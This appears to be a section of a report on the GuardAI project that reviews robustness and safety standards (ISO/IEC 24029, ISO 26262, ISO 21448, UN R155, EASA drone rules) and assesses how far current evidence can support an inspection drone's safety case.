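Mavroyiannos and colleagues collected 886 standards, 734 published and 152 in draft, from five committees that deal with AI, information security and testing. They screened these by title and then by scope, and listed 28 published standards on GuardAI's knowledge portal. For detailed study, they chose two of the 28, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, and four drafts that the project hopes to influence.

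The search did not include the committees that write standards for cars and aircraft, so the list contains none of the main car safety standards, although one of GuardAI's use cases is a connected vehicle. The four drafts omit prEN 18282 but include a European method for evaluating computer vision, to which GuardAI could contribute its measurements of attacks on edge devices.

GuardAI applies another standard from the list, ISO/IEC 5259-1 on data quality, to its drone images. The team screens one frame in 12 and discards those with significant motion blur. This makes labelling more reliable, but a drone in flight can't discard blurred frames so easily. Unless the team adds blur back during training and testing, the detector may be less reliable in flight than in tests.

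### What ISO/IEC 24029 measures

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, including measuring performance on altered test images, proving properties mathematically and running trials. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a chosen range.

Suppose a tiny network receives one brightness value x and calculates two scores:

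cable = 3 × ReLU(2x − 1), sky = 2x

For any x from 0.85 to 0.95, the "cable" score lies between 2.1 and 2.7 and the "sky" score between 1.7 and 1.9. The lowest "cable" score is above the highest "sky" score. This proves, without testing each value, that the network's output is "cable" throughout the range.

If the range is 0.8 to 1, the scores lie between 1.8 and 3 for "cable" and between 1.6 and 2 for "sky". These ranges overlap, so the simple method can't prove that "cable" scores higher at every point, even though it does. More exact methods can settle such cases, but they need more computation, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the network.

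A developer can use these methods to report, for example, that the model's answer stays the same on 70% of test images when any pixel changes by up to two brightness levels. Neither part specifies whether 70% is enough, or whether two levels is the right limit for a drone. A stable answer can be wrong, and a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a printed patch. Both documents are voluntary, and neither is a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

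### Cars

Carmakers need several standards because each covers a different cause of harm.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions, such as a bit flip or a programming error | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles, including its data and training | Published in 2024 as a provisional specification |
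| ISO/SAE 21434 | Managing cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's life | Published in 2021 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a carmaker's security processes and its vehicles | Mandatory for all new cars in the EU since July 2024 |

ISO 26262 rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level, by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The standard suits hardware faults well because engineers can measure how often a chip fails and how many of its errors a checksum catches.

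A car that recognises every cone but gives too much priority to other hazards may have no malfunction in this sense. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, and developers who follow it search for the conditions that trigger the failure and work to reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both standards and helps developers make a safety argument for a learned component, but they still have to justify their own targets.

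UN Regulation 155 is the only legal requirement in the table. Authorities check how a carmaker identifies threats, tests its defences and responds to attacks. The Regulation's list of threats mostly covers servers, communication links, updates and vehicle data. It does not set a minimum accuracy for recognising traffic signs that have been altered with stickers.

### Aircraft and drones

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is introducing AI rules in steps. In 2024, it published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team. In November 2025, it published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which was open for comments until February 2026. EASA has left more autonomous systems for later, so a drone that avoids obstacles without human supervision is among the harder cases.

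Many drone inspection flights don't need the same approval as an airliner. They need an authorisation based on the risk of the particular operation, which depends on factors such as how many people are below. An operator can therefore reduce the evidence it needs by flying over empty land, at lower speed or in better weather. These limits narrow the claim that the safety case must support, which is often easier than improving the neural network.

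### What a hardened drone could prove today

The table shows how well the published evidence supports the main claims in the inspection drone's safety case, assuming the manufacturer built the drone with GuardAI's tools and the best methods from other teams.

| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| It stops for any obstacle that its lidar detects | A braking rule that engineers can verify, but no flight tests | Partial |
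| It still finds obstacles when its camera deteriorates | Adding infrared raised detection scores under random noise | Weak |
| It detects a false position | Satellite images reduced small errors, but nobody reported an alarm rate for spoofing | Weak |
| Faint image changes don't mislead it | VisionGuard is too slow, and its results may reflect gradient masking | Weak |
| Printed patches can't hide a pylon | Tests on other images, without attacks adapted to the defence | Weak |
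| Bit flips don't cause a collision | Checksums and monitors that other teams tested separately | Weak |
| A thief can't copy the model | Extraction tests on other Jetson computers found leaks | None |
| Every frame meets the deadline | Average processing times only | None |

The strongest claim depends least on the neural network. The claim about meeting deadlines may be the easiest to improve, since the team could measure the slowest frames on the finished drone, although measurements wouldn't rule out a slower one.

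### Can current methods support the strictest levels?

For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem for conventional software in 1993. Industry usually answers that a strict development process provides confidence that testing can't. Sceptics of certifying neural networks reply that this argument is much weaker for a neural network, because nobody can check its millions of weights against a specification.

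In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties of small neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so the researchers could define many dangerous situations exactly. A high-definition image has about six million values, and nobody can define a pylon in terms of them. The result is good evidence that engineers could certify some small networks, but little evidence that they could certify a drone's obstacle detector.

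Supporters also argue that the network doesn't have to meet the whole safety requirement alone. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict requirement between sufficiently independent parts. A simple monitor can meet the full ASIL D requirement, while the complex function it supervises needs only ordinary quality management. A drone maker could likewise concentrate its strongest evidence on the braking monitor.

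This is convincing when a simple sensor can reliably measure the hazard, but it fails when only a learned model can recognise the danger. A distance check can stop a car before it hits a cone, but it can't tell that the lane beyond the cones is closed. Nobody has yet shown how to certify that kind of judgement at the strictest levels, so the manufacturer has to keep the vehicle out of situations that depend on it, as Waymo did by taking its cars off freeways.
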